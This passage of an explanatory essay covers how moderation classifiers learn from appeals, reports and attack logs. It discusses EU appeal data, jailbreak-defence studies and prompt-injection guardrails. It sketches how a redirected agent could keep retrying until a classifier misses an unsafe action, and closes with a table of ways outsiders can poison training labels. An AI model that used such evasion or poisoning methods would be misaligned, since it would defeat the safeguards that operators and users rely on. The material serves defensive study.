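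Adam and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals. A clinician cannot set aside a prediction she has seen, so they propose recording her opinion before and immediately after she sees it, for a random fraction of patients to limit the disruption. The difference between her two answers shows how much the prediction influenced her. Getting an uninfluenced opinion is easier in moderation, because a platform can send the same post to someone who hasn't seen the prediction.

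For example, a platform could send each of 600 removed posts to two reviewers and show the classifier's score to only one of them. Suppose the reviewers who don't see the score find 30 posts that the rules permit, while those who see it find 20. Seeing the score may be causing reviewers to miss a third of the wrongful removals. If the two groups had judged different samples of 600 posts, the gap of 10 could easily have been due to chance. Using the same posts removes much of that uncertainty, although reviewers will still disagree for reasons unrelated to the score.

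Blind review loses the benefits that Deodhar and colleagues found in hints, so a platform may want two pools of reviewers. Those who clear the daily queue can use hints to work faster and miss less. A separate pool can label the test data without them. Deodhar and colleagues partly followed this design. Their experts had no productivity targets and could spend longer on each video, and the team tested the improved classifiers on labels collected without model-generated segments.

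A separate pool of reviewers can still pick up the classifier's opinion indirectly, for instance if they are trained on past automatic removals. An AI reviewer can too, so to be a useful check it would need to learn mostly from blind human labels, and people would still need to test it on the classifier's known mistakes.

None of this works unless each label carries a record of who or what produced it and, if a person did, whether they had seen the classifier's score. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they worried about training on it later. Storing each label's origin in an enforcement system's database is far easier than marking text that will circulate on the internet.

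With that record, engineers can calculate the ratio of independent to model-made labels for each range of scores. Suppose people blindly label a random 600 of every 6,000 automatic removals, and the other 5,400 keep the rule's label. Taori and Hashimoto's factor for removals is then 10, where previously the formula gave no limit. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes a fixed population and each retraining changes which posts score above 0.9.

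## What can appeals teach a classifier?

Human reviewers never see most automatic removals, and those they do see usually reach them through an appeal. In the running example, the rule removed 6,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly. Suppose some of the affected users appeal, and reviewers decide their cases as follows.

| Removed posts | Total | Appealed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted (wrongly removed) | 300 | 60 | 48 |
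| Violating (correctly removed) | 5,700 | 285 | 9 |
| All | 6,000 | 345 | 57 |

A removal overturned on appeal is an attractive label because the classifier was usually both confident (a score of at least 0.9) and wrong. Reviewing appeals is also an efficient way to find these mistakes. Here, reviewers found 48 wrongful removals in 345 appeals, whereas they would have to check about 960 randomly chosen removals to find as many.

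TSPA's *User Appeals* explains that people who appeal usually sincerely believe they followed the rules, while blatant offenders rarely appeal. In the example, users appeal 20% of the time when their post followed the rules and 5% of the time when it broke them.

That difference makes appeals a poor way to measure errors. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is 16.5% (57 of 345), but the true error rate among removals is 5%, or 300 wrongful removals. A team would estimate about 990 if it took appealed removals as typical, but only 57, under 1% of removals, if it assumed every unappealed removal was right. It could not detect either mistake from the appeal records alone.

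Weighting could correct an exploration sample because the platform had set each item's chance of selection, but the platform did not set the chance of an appeal. That chance depends partly on whether the removal was wrong, which is what the team wants to know.

### What the labels are worth

If engineers label every removal as violating, applying the appeal results corrects 48 of the 300 wrong labels and makes 9 correct ones wrong. This cuts the errors to 261, a 13% reduction, with appeals covering fewer than 6% of the removals.

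Of the 57 posts whose removals were overturned, 48 (84%) really were permitted. Of the 288 posts whose appeals were rejected, 12 (4.2%) were also permitted, about the same share as among the removals that nobody appealed (240 of 5,655). A rejected appeal in this example is therefore no better as a label than an unappealed removal, even though a person has reviewed the post. The review removes some errors, but the appealed posts contained more errors to begin with.

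Engineers could also mistakenly train on appealed removals alone. Violating posts make up 83% of that set but 95% of all removals. Unless they corrected for the difference, the retrained classifier would tend to score a typical removed post at around 0.83. The fixed rule would then send such a post to review instead of removing it.

Reviewers can also reverse a decision for reasons other than the classifier misreading the post. Suppose a pharmacy appeals the removal of an advertisement and sends in its licence. The platform restores the advertisement, but the classifier's input doesn't include licences. If the platform retrains the classifier with only the text and the label "not violating", it will give lower scores to identical advertisements from unlicensed sellers. The platform could give the classifier information about licences or leave the case out of training.

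Edited content causes a similar problem. TSPA gives the example of website owners who are penalised by search engines for spam and clean up their sites before appealing. If the appeal succeeds, the decision applies to the new version of the site, so using it to label the stored copy of the old version would be wrong.

Changes in policy are harder to notice. According to TSPA, platforms rarely review old removals after changing a rule, but they may apply the new rule when a user appeals an old removal. If a platform relaxes its policy on swearing, one of two identical removed posts might come back because its author appealed, while the other stays down. The training set then gives the two posts opposite labels, even though each label was correct under the policy in force at the time. Recording the policy version with each label would let engineers separate them.

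Some reversals are acts of goodwill. A reviewer may restore a borderline post because the author has a clean record, or because the platform prefers to give people the benefit of the doubt on appeal. This may be a sensible way to treat people, but a classifier retrained on these reversals learns a more lenient standard than the written policy sets.

### Authors who appeal and people who report

Selection does more damage when some groups appeal much more often than others. Suppose the 300 wrongful removals consist of 150 listings by small traders and 150 posts in a slang that the classifier misclassifies as abuse. Traders lose money when a listing disappears, so 50 of them appeal, and 40 succeed. Only 10 of the slang users appeal, and 8 succeed. The totals are still 60 appeals and 48 successes, but the next training set will contain corrections for 27% of the wrongly removed listings and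 only 5% of the wrongly removed slang posts.

Suppose each retraining reduces wrongful removals of each kind by the share of them that appeals corrected. After five rounds, the rule would still wrongly remove about 32 listings and 114 slang posts. Wrongful removals would have fallen by half, from 300 to 146, while correct overturns would have fallen by 70%, from 48 to about 15. Judging the classifier by successful appeals would therefore overstate its improvement, because the remaining mistakes mostly affect people who don't appeal. Real retraining is less regular, and corrected listings might also improve how the classifier handles slang, but it will tend to learn most about the groups that appeal most often.

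Authors' appeals reveal only the classifier's false positives, while user reports reveal posts it missed. When a reviewer confirms a report, the resulting label pushes up the classifier's scores for similar posts. Some platforms also accept what TSPA calls reporter appeals, in which the person who reported a post objects to the decision to leave it up.

The two pressures may balance in total without balancing for each kind of content. If confirmed reports added 48 "violating" labels, all on abusive posts that used the slang, they would match the 48 successful appeals in number. But scores would fall for listings and rise for posts that used the slang, including harmless ones. This could happen even if everyone reported and appealed in good faith.

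Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how lopsided these pressures can be. The centre is an independent body that reviews disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed 229 removals for adult nudity and 18 complaints about nudity left up. Its decisions would have restored 111 nude images and taken down 11. For hate speech, it reviewed 77 removals and 1,433 complaints about posts left up, and its decisions would have restored 35 posts and taken down 1,006.

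A classifier trained on these decisions would probably become more lenient about nudity and much stricter about hate speech. That might be right, since the platforms may have been too strict about nudity and too lax about hate speech, but the counts can't establish it. People who see themselves as targets of hate speech have more reason to report it than most people have to report a nude photograph. The centre can also often open a post that is still online through the user's link, but it has to get a removed post from the platform. This difference in access contributes to the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

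### AppealMod

Platforms influence who appeals by how much work they require. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community of over 29 million users where volunteer moderators decide appeals from people they have banned. Over four months in 2022, 438 users appealed in the usual way, while another 442 had to complete a form about their past behaviour and the community's rules before moderators saw their appeal. The median completion time was just under five minutes.

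Only 131 of the 442 finished the form, so moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read. They granted 42 appeals, compared with 48 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Users were especially likely to give up if they had written abusive appeals or if their first message resembled earlier unsuccessful appeals, as judged by a model the researchers had trained on 6,543 past cases.

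The form also nearly tripled the overturn rate among appeals that moderators saw, from 11% (48 of 438) to 32% (42 of 131), even though moderators reinstated about the same number of people. Only the effort required to appeal had changed, so treating the overturn rate as an error rate would wrongly suggest that moderators had become three times as likely to ban people by mistake. Comparing overturn rates between platforms has the same problem, since an appeal may take one click on one platform and ten minutes on another.

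It is less certain that the form did no harm to deserving users. Of everyone who appealed, 11.0% succeeded in the control group and 9.5% in the group given the form. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of 2.5 percentage points to a loss of 5.5, so the experiment can't rule out that the form prevented up to half of the reinstatements. The extra information on the form may also have persuaded moderators to grant some appeals they would otherwise have rejected, which could offset other successful appeals that the form prevented. Atreja and colleagues point out that the form was only in English and that people who speak it as a second language may have been more likely to give up, but they collected no user data that would show whether this happened.

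These reinstatements would also make poor training labels. Moderators wanted to know whether a banned user had reflected and understood the rules. One explained that when a user states a willingness to follow the guidelines, "that, to me, is enough for someone to be unbanned". A moderator who unbans someone for this reason is giving them another chance, without deciding that the original post was acceptable. A classifier trained to treat the post as acceptable would start letting similar posts through.

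### Overturn rates in the EU

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) gives people a legal right to appeal moderation decisions. Online platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they tell the user about a decision. Users can appeal removals, account suspensions and limits on earning money, and people who reported a post can appeal the decision on their report. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which can't be decided solely by automated means. Micro and small companies are generally exempt.

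Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, such as Appeals Centre Europe. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to accept the result.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and won 30% of those appeals. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that in the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, and the companies reversed 35% of them.

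Outside bodies overturn platform decisions at higher rates. According to the Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the platform decisions that it could review on the merits, including 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up. It overturned 35% of account suspensions, based on fewer than 150 cases.

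None of these percentages measures how often platforms make mistakes. The Commission's 30% covers people who complained to the platform, while the 52% and 59% cover a much smaller group who went on to contact an outside body, many of them presumably after losing the first appeal. People must also fill in Appeals Centre Europe's forms in one of seven languages, which exclude Romanian, Greek and Czech, among others. The centre attributes its busiest month partly to strong engagement from user groups, so the mix of cases also depends on which users are organised.

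The centre's outcomes can also be misleading if used directly as training labels. The centre made 10,285 decisions in the year and found for the user in 9,092 of them, or 88%. But in 7,378 of those 9,092 cases, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content, so no reviewer judged whether the post or account broke a rule. If an engineer labelled every decision for the user as a moderation error, 81% of those labels would reflect only the platform's failure to supply the content.

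### A lower bound on wrongful removals

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that appeals can still help check a platform's claims about itself. They agree that appeals give a poor estimate of how many removals were wrong, because the people who appeal are unrepresentative. But each genuine reversal is a wrongful removal that the platform has admitted, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as genuine reversals.

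Let *F* be the number of wrongful removals in some batch, *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and ε the share of those reversals that did not really concede an error. Then

(1 − ε)*R* ≤ *F*.

In the running example, *R* is 57 and ε is 9/57, so the left side is 48, which is below the true 300. If fewer people had appealed, the bound would be lower and less informative, but still true. It would also be true if only traders had appealed, so the argument doesn't depend on who appeals or why. An early count also gives a valid bound, since later appeals can only add to it.

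The bound does depend on how the platform keeps its records:

- Every counted reversal must belong to the batch of removals under examination, and each removal can count only once. A count of reversals made in March fails this test if some of them concern posts that the platform removed in February.
- The second reviewer must have judged the same evidence under the same version of the policy and by the same standard. The pharmacy's licence and the relaxed rule on swearing both break this condition.
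- The platform needs a believable upper limit for ε, to allow for reviewers' mistakes and goodwill.

"Wrongful" here means wrong by the platform's own standard. If the standard is bad, or if everyone who applies it shares the same misunderstanding, reversals will be rare and the bound will be uninformative. TSPA notes that platforms commonly use the same tools and systems for appeals as for the original review. This keeps the two reviews consistent but makes the second reviewer more likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

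For AI agents, the second condition would exclude most apparent appeals. When a user overrides a block and lets the action run, the company hasn't conceded that the block was wrong. The bound would require reversals by someone with authority to apply the security policy, such as a member of the company's security staff.

### Testing a target

A platform can compare the bound with an error budget, the highest rate of wrongful removals that it has said it will accept. In the illustration that Agarwal and colleagues give, a platform makes a million removals and aims for 97% precision, so its budget is 3%, or 30,000 wrongful removals. It then reverses 47,000. Unless a large share of those reversals were not genuine, it has missed its target. The result holds as long as ε is below

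1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%.

To maintain that it met its target, the platform would have to claim that more than a third of its own successful appeals were undeserved. It would not need to sample appeals or wait for them all, because the count would pass 30,000 after about 64% of the reversals had come in. The target must have been set before the results were known and must apply to that particular batch of removals. If it is a long-run average or an aspiration, one bad batch doesn't prove that the platform missed it.

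If the invented platform in the running example had a 3% error budget, it could make up to 180 wrongful removals. It actually makes 300, but the bound shows only 48, so the check would miss the breach. To detect it, reviewers would have to overturn more than 180 of the 300, or over 60% of all wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues insist that failing to find a breach is not evidence of good moderation. They also say that the method would be correct but useless if reversals in practice fall far below error budgets everywhere.

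Nobody has yet shown which situation is more common. The paper says it is "theoretical work only, and no evaluation was conducted". The Commission's total of almost 50 million reversals suggests the counts can be large, but it combines many platforms and kinds of decision and leaves out the total number of removals. A company like Meta has the records to run the test on a single policy and market, and the paper includes a protocol for doing so.

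The same reasoning puts an upper limit on recall. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a confirmed report, that post is an admitted miss. With a million removals and 140,000 admitted misses, recall can be at most about 88% even if every removal was correct, so the platform has certainly missed a 95% target. This calculation requires a complete list of the ways the platform removes content. If the count leaves out some correct removals, the calculated maximum may be too low, and the platform may seem to have missed the target when it hasn't.

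Comparing reversals with an audit can reveal a biased sample or mismatched records, but it can't detect a classifier that is getting worse while the audit correctly measures the decline. Suppose reviewers check a random sample from a million removals and conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that no more than 20,000 of the million were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the platform then reverses 25,000 removals, the fault lies in the measurement. If the reversals are genuine, they can exceed the audit's upper limit only when the true number of wrongful removals does too, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with a sound audit. This holds however bad the moderation is, because an accurate audit of a worse system gives a higher limit.

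### Accuracy figures and the incentive to reject appeals

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides the reporting templates. According to Agarwal and colleagues, companies use these templates to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content and to explain how they calculated each figure.

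Neither the law nor the templates specify what "accuracy" should be calculated from, so the hypothetical platform could report very different figures for the same 6,000 removals. It could report 99% by counting every removal that was not overturned as accurate, about 95% by checking a random sample of its removals, or 83% by using the share of appeals it rejected.

The 99% figure is the easiest to produce, because the platform already holds the records, and the easiest to raise. If reviewers granted 20 appeals instead of 57, reported accuracy would rise from 99.05% to 99.67%. If the platform hid the appeal button and nobody found it, reported accuracy would reach 100%, even though all 300 wrongful removals would still have happened. The classifier would also get worse, because engineers would have fewer corrections to train it on and would keep more permitted posts in the dataset labeled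 as violations.

Rejecting appeals also defeats the lower bound, since it reduces *R*. If a platform sets its target in terms of overturned decisions, the bound can't test whether the platform met it, because the target and the evidence are then the same number. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare an error budget in advance, independently of appeals, and publish it beside the number of reversals. EU law requires companies to report what happened but not to commit to a target, so a platform may currently have no public target. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose a target so generous that it would always meet it.

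The Commission has put some pressure on platforms over their appeal processes. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's note, reads the Commission's preliminary findings as a signal that easy reporting and robust appeals are core obligations, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue for breaches. Easier appeals would bring in more corrections from people who currently give up, but also more appeals with no merit.

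### The Colombian police cartoon

Successful appeals improve a system only if somebody traces them back to what caused the removals. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a case in which this did not happen. The case involved a matching bank, which is simpler than a classifier. A bank stores digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have judged to violate a policy, and software can remove matching images automatically.

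In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a scene of officers beating someone. A reviewer mistakenly put the image in a bank for criminal organisations, although Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank. Facebook removed the post in January 2022. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time citing its policy on violence and incitement.

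In total, 215 users appealed the removal of the same cartoon, and 210 of them won. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers at around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later the image was still in the bank. Meta took it out and reversed the remaining removals only after the Board had selected the case.

Each successful appeal had restored one post and left the bank unchanged, so the software could keep removing copies. A classifier can have the same problem. Restoring a post that scored 0.93 does not change the classifier, so an identical post will get the same score until the next release. Even the next release may not fix this, since one corrected label may count for little among thousands of similar posts labelled as violating.

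The case also shows that the number of appeals can fall far short of the number of wrongful removals. Every removal of the cartoon was wrong, but only 215 led to appeals. Meta checked how many removals there had been but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the scale of the error extremely disproportionate.

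The 210 reversals amount to a single training example because they all concern the same image. They would give a classifier strong evidence that this cartoon is permitted, but very little about other political cartoons. The five rejected appeals would add contradictory labels for the same image.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated in June 2023) describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams had. It paused enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if these made up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers could then move a permitted image to an "ignore" bank to prevent further removals. For some established banks, staff pulled out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish error rates for each policy's banks, arguing that they would be misleading without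 more context.

An ignore bank takes effect without retraining and protects even an image that the classifier still scores at 0.93. But it matches only images already added to it. The decision on a new cartoon about police violence would still depend on what the classifier had learned, and if the classifier got it wrong and the cartoon's author did not appeal, nobody might notice the mistake.

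## What does training on attack logs gain, and what does it cost?

Attack logs mostly show violations that got past a classifier or were meant to, while appeals mostly show permitted posts that it blocked. A cartoonist whose cartoon is blocked doesn't usually redraw it to suit the classifier, but a spammer whose messages stop arriving will keep changing them until they arrive again. Such changes in violating material, when enforcement provokes them, are called adversarial drift. Without retraining, a classifier may still recognise last year's attacks while its recall on this year's falls.

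### How fast does a frozen classifier decay?

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four common kinds of malware detector on apps from the first two years and tested them on later apps without retraining. The detector that did best at the start missed 1.7% of malicious apps from the training years, 51% of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those from 2018 to 2025. These are averages, and results varied a great deal from year to year.

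False alarms fell over the same period, from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%. A team that judged its detector by complaints about wrongful blocking might have thought the detector was improving. The same could happen on the platform in the running example. As spammers changed their wording, fewer of their posts would reach the 0.9 threshold, so removals and appeals would both decline.

Email filters seem to decay more slowly. In tests over three phases of changing spam tactics, *EvoMail* (2025) reports that its own detector lost about 0.05 of AUC and the other detectors lost 0.06 to 0.07. *AURA* (2026) describes an email detector whose F1 score was 0.99 on data like its training set and 0.94 to 0.95 on phishing and spam collected between 2015 and 2025. That second test may have been too easy, because its legitimate messages came from the Enron corpus of office email from around 2000, which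 is probably easier to tell from recent phishing than recent office email would be.

Retraining helps, but not for long. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that detectors of malware-generated web addresses degraded rapidly within one or two years, even when trained on 2023 data. *TESSERACT* (2024) likewise finds that malware classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

A team may not need to retrain on a fixed schedule. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compares regular retraining with retraining only when a statistical test detects drift. Retraining only after drift was only marginally less accurate and needed far fewer updates. Some adaptation doesn't need a new model. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes a field test with the security company Barracuda Networks in which a detector recalculated each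 day how much phishing had come from each sending network. Over nearly five months, this increased the number of emails flagged as phishing each day by 3% to 5%.

### Rapid response

For language models, the logged attacks are often jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide harmful information it would normally refuse to give. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should get better at noticing new jailbreaks and blocking similar ones quickly, instead of expecting any fixed defence to hold.

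A handful of logged attacks is too little to train on, so researchers had a language model write 1,000 variants of each kind of attack, in the same style but with different harmful requests. They then trained a classifier that screens prompts on these variants and on ordinary harmless queries. Starting from one example of each of six kinds of attack, this method reduced the success rate of those attacks by an average of 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of modified versions that the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. Without the synthetic variants, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000.

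The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries, but Peng and colleagues had reset its threshold after training to keep refusals steady, which a platform with a fixed threshold would not do. They also drew their harmless training and test queries from the same public collection, whose compilers had filtered out inappropriate content, so the test contained few of the harmless questions most likely to resemble an attack.

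Peng and colleagues write that this approach suits real misuse only if developers can find jailbreaks and update the system before attackers can do much with them, and if a single failure would not be very harmful. When one answer could cause a disaster, blocking similar answers afterward is too late. The same would apply to an agent that could wipe a production database with one command.

### What developers have measured since

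*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained largely on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics, called a constitution. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

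A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The human red-teaming therefore tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems, three of them newer designs. They counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

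| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Adds a cheaper first screen | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version's first screen adds little computation because it reuses calculations that the protected model has already made. The version's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, during which it ran without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own measurement of the previous generation, 0.073%, is a closer comparison. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be below 0.05%.

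The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table because the counts are small. If the production version were no more robust than the previous generation, we would expect red-teamers to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The second system in the table also shows that retraining isn't always the right response to an attack log. The log showed that the previous generation missed some attacks because one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the response. Anthropic's team responded by giving both to the kind of classifier it already used for prompts, with no special training for the new task.

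*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to rapid response, which the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other software checks the labels and selects the most useful examples for training. A new version of the classifier goes into service if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

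Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. For one category of misinformation, F1 rose from 22 to 99. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Most of the tests used Sangfor's own traffic, but the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from outside research.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

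An attack log contains only the attacks that people or software noticed. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a month and the platform notices 400 of them. After retraining, the classifier blocks 99% of attempts like those 400 but only 20% of the rest. A test drawn from the log will show that the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, when the true figure is about 52%.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that needs a median of only two update steps to adapt to a new attack, but it starts adapting only when an anomaly detector flags unusual prompts. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new categories of misinformation, the requests looked ordinary, so the detector never flagged them and the guardrail learned nothing about them. This shows that the way a system discovers attacks limits what it can learn from them. It is not a fair test of AdaptiveGuard's overall quality, because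 Ming and colleagues chose the categories and AdaptiveGuard's designers had built it for jailbreaks.

Sangfor's system also depends on someone noticing new categories of harmful content. According to Ming and colleagues, the company learns of them mainly from customers, such as a bank that saw requests for help with gambling. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices a new category.

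Even a large paid search misses attacks. No participant in Anthropic's bounty program found a single jailbreak that got the third system in the table to answer all the target questions. Experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Academic benchmarks also miss attacks. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malicious only if at least four antivirus products had flagged it, so their 64% leaves out malware that few or no products recognised.

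### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Attack logs also contain much ordinary language. Suppose a spam campaign sends messages about refunds, and engineers add 500 of them to the training set. If 20,000 harmless posts also mention refunds, and retraining raises the scores of 5% of them above 0.9, the rule will wrongly remove 1,000 more posts. The platform's wrongful removals would rise from 300 to 1,300, though the additional removals would make up only 0.1% of all items.

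*InjecGuard* (2024) finds this effect in guardrails against prompt injection. The models had learned to associate words such as "ignore" with attacks, and flagged harmless sentences that contained them. The paper introduces a test set of harmless prompts with one, two or three such words, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses to test newer guardrails. One, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two others flagged none, so the problem is avoidable.

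One of those two was ShieldGemma, which performed poorly on the new threats in Ming and colleagues' tests. A guardrail can avoid false positives by flagging very little. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the test may also understate how often guardrails block realistic questions about security, because its prompts are written around trigger words.

Averages over all traffic hide whose harmless queries are blocked. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, but blocked an additional 3.4% of users' chemistry-related queries. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from one chemistry test and 26% from a much harder one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

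The usual remedy is to train on harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding to the training data the harmless topics that an earlier version had wrongly refused. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's guardrail blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the style of one new jailbreak, but 1.7% after retraining on both harmful and harmless requests in that style.

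Examples labeled harmless must actually be harmless, which is hardest to judge when they resemble attacks. Sharma and colleagues left automated red-teaming data out of their later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to restricted content and made the labels noisy. The training set also needs easy examples. When Ming and colleagues trained only on examples that the old version had classified wrongly or with low confidence, the new version wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless requests related to gambling. Adding some easy examples cut this to 1.5%.

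### When old attacks work again

Retraining on new data can also make a classifier worse at detecting earlier attacks. Successful enforcement makes this more likely, because attackers abandon methods that no longer work. Suppose a platform retrains its classifier only on the last 90 days of data. In January the classifier starts blocking a spam campaign, and the spammers give up. By June the training set has no examples of the campaign, so the retrained classifier may miss it if a spammer tries it again.

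Freeman's remedy is to keep the old attacks and the old models. Old attacks can stay in the training set and also serve as a test before release. An old model can run beside the new one, so that the platform catches an item if either version flags it. Running both can catch more attacks, but it also adds false positives. If each version wrongly removes 300 permitted posts, and 200 of those posts are the same, running both wrongly removes 400.

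Several results support keeping old data. Haque and colleagues cite earlier malware research in which reusing old examples reduced forgetting. Sangfor trains every new version from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept. The model's F1 score on the first new threat was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth. Scores on five of six general safety benchmarks also rose between the original version and the last, but six updates over a few months are a short test.

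*AdaptiveGuard* also reports little forgetting, but the test used familiar kinds of prompts. It doesn't show whether the system would still block an unusual attack that it learned to block several updates ago.

### What a visible block teaches the attacker

Attackers also learn from enforcement. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on Google's experience with abuse and advises platforms to give as little feedback as possible and delay it as long as they can. He also advises them to withhold confidence scores and detailed error codes, and to limit how often anyone can test the classifier.

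Suppose a spammer posts 100 versions of a message in one day. If the platform removes the violating ones within seconds, she knows by evening which versions survived. If it instead suspends her account three days later, she learns that at least one version was detected, but not which. She then needs more time and more accounts to find out which versions get through, and the platform has more time to retrain.

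While the platform waits, other people see the spam. Delayed or vague responses also hurt legitimate users, who can't correct or appeal a decision they don't know about or understand. Delay therefore suits suspending accounts for spam much better than removing threats of violence, which the platform needs to do at once.

Delayed enforcement suits AI agents least of all, since a block has to come before the action to prevent it. A company can still withhold the classifier's score and limit the number of attempts. Claude Code, for example, asks the user after repeated blocks, which limits attempts. Without such a limit, a redirected agent could keep trying until it found an action that was no safer but that the classifier missed.

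### Retraining or a new rule?

Engineers who find a new attack can retrain the classifier or write a rule that blocks it. Peng and colleagues compared the two. To create the rules, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed attack and its synthetic variants, then refined them to avoid matching a set of harmless prompts. With one example of each attack, both approaches cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. Against modified attacks, the rules lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier did.

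A rule is usually faster than retraining. Once written and tested, it can take effect immediately, while Sangfor's automated retraining takes most of a day. So Roblox's idea of using rules generated from user reports until retraining is finished makes sense.

Rules are also easier to inspect and undo. Anyone with access can read a text pattern and search past traffic for everything it would have blocked. If the pattern causes trouble, deleting it restores the earlier decisions. Undoing a retraining means going back to the previous model, which also discards everything else the new one learned. If one release taught the classifier about six attacks and the examples of one attack caused false positives, going back would reopen the system to the other five until engineers could train a replacement.

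Anthropic's constitution falls somewhere between the two. People can read and edit the list of permitted and restricted topics, but the list describes only what they want the classifier to do, so they still have to test what it learned.

For most incidents, a platform would probably do best to write a narrow rule first, then retrain the classifier, and remove the rule once the classifier catches the attack without it. If the platform kept every emergency rule, it would eventually have a set of rules that few people understand, and each one would keep blocking harmless items that match it.

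If the platform trains on what the temporary rule blocked, it needs to check those items first, as it would with automatic removals. Deleting the rule afterward won't remove its mistakes from the classifier.

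## Who can write to the training set, and how far can they move it?

Many people outside a platform can indirectly add labels to its training set, though none can open the database itself. Spammers add labels when the platform logs their attempts, and users add them when they report a post or win an appeal. Poisoning is the deliberate use of this access to change what the next classifier learns.

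| Who | To make the classifier lenient | To turn it against innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Users who report | Mark spam as legitimate | Report a rival's permitted posts |
| Users who appeal | Contest correct removals in bulk | Contest decisions to leave a target's posts up |
| Reviewers | Approve violating posts | Confirm unfounded reports |
| Attackers whose attempts are logged | Reveal only some of their methods | Fill their attacks with innocent wording |
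| Other vendors whose labels are copied | Share violating items marked as clean | Share clean items marked as violating |

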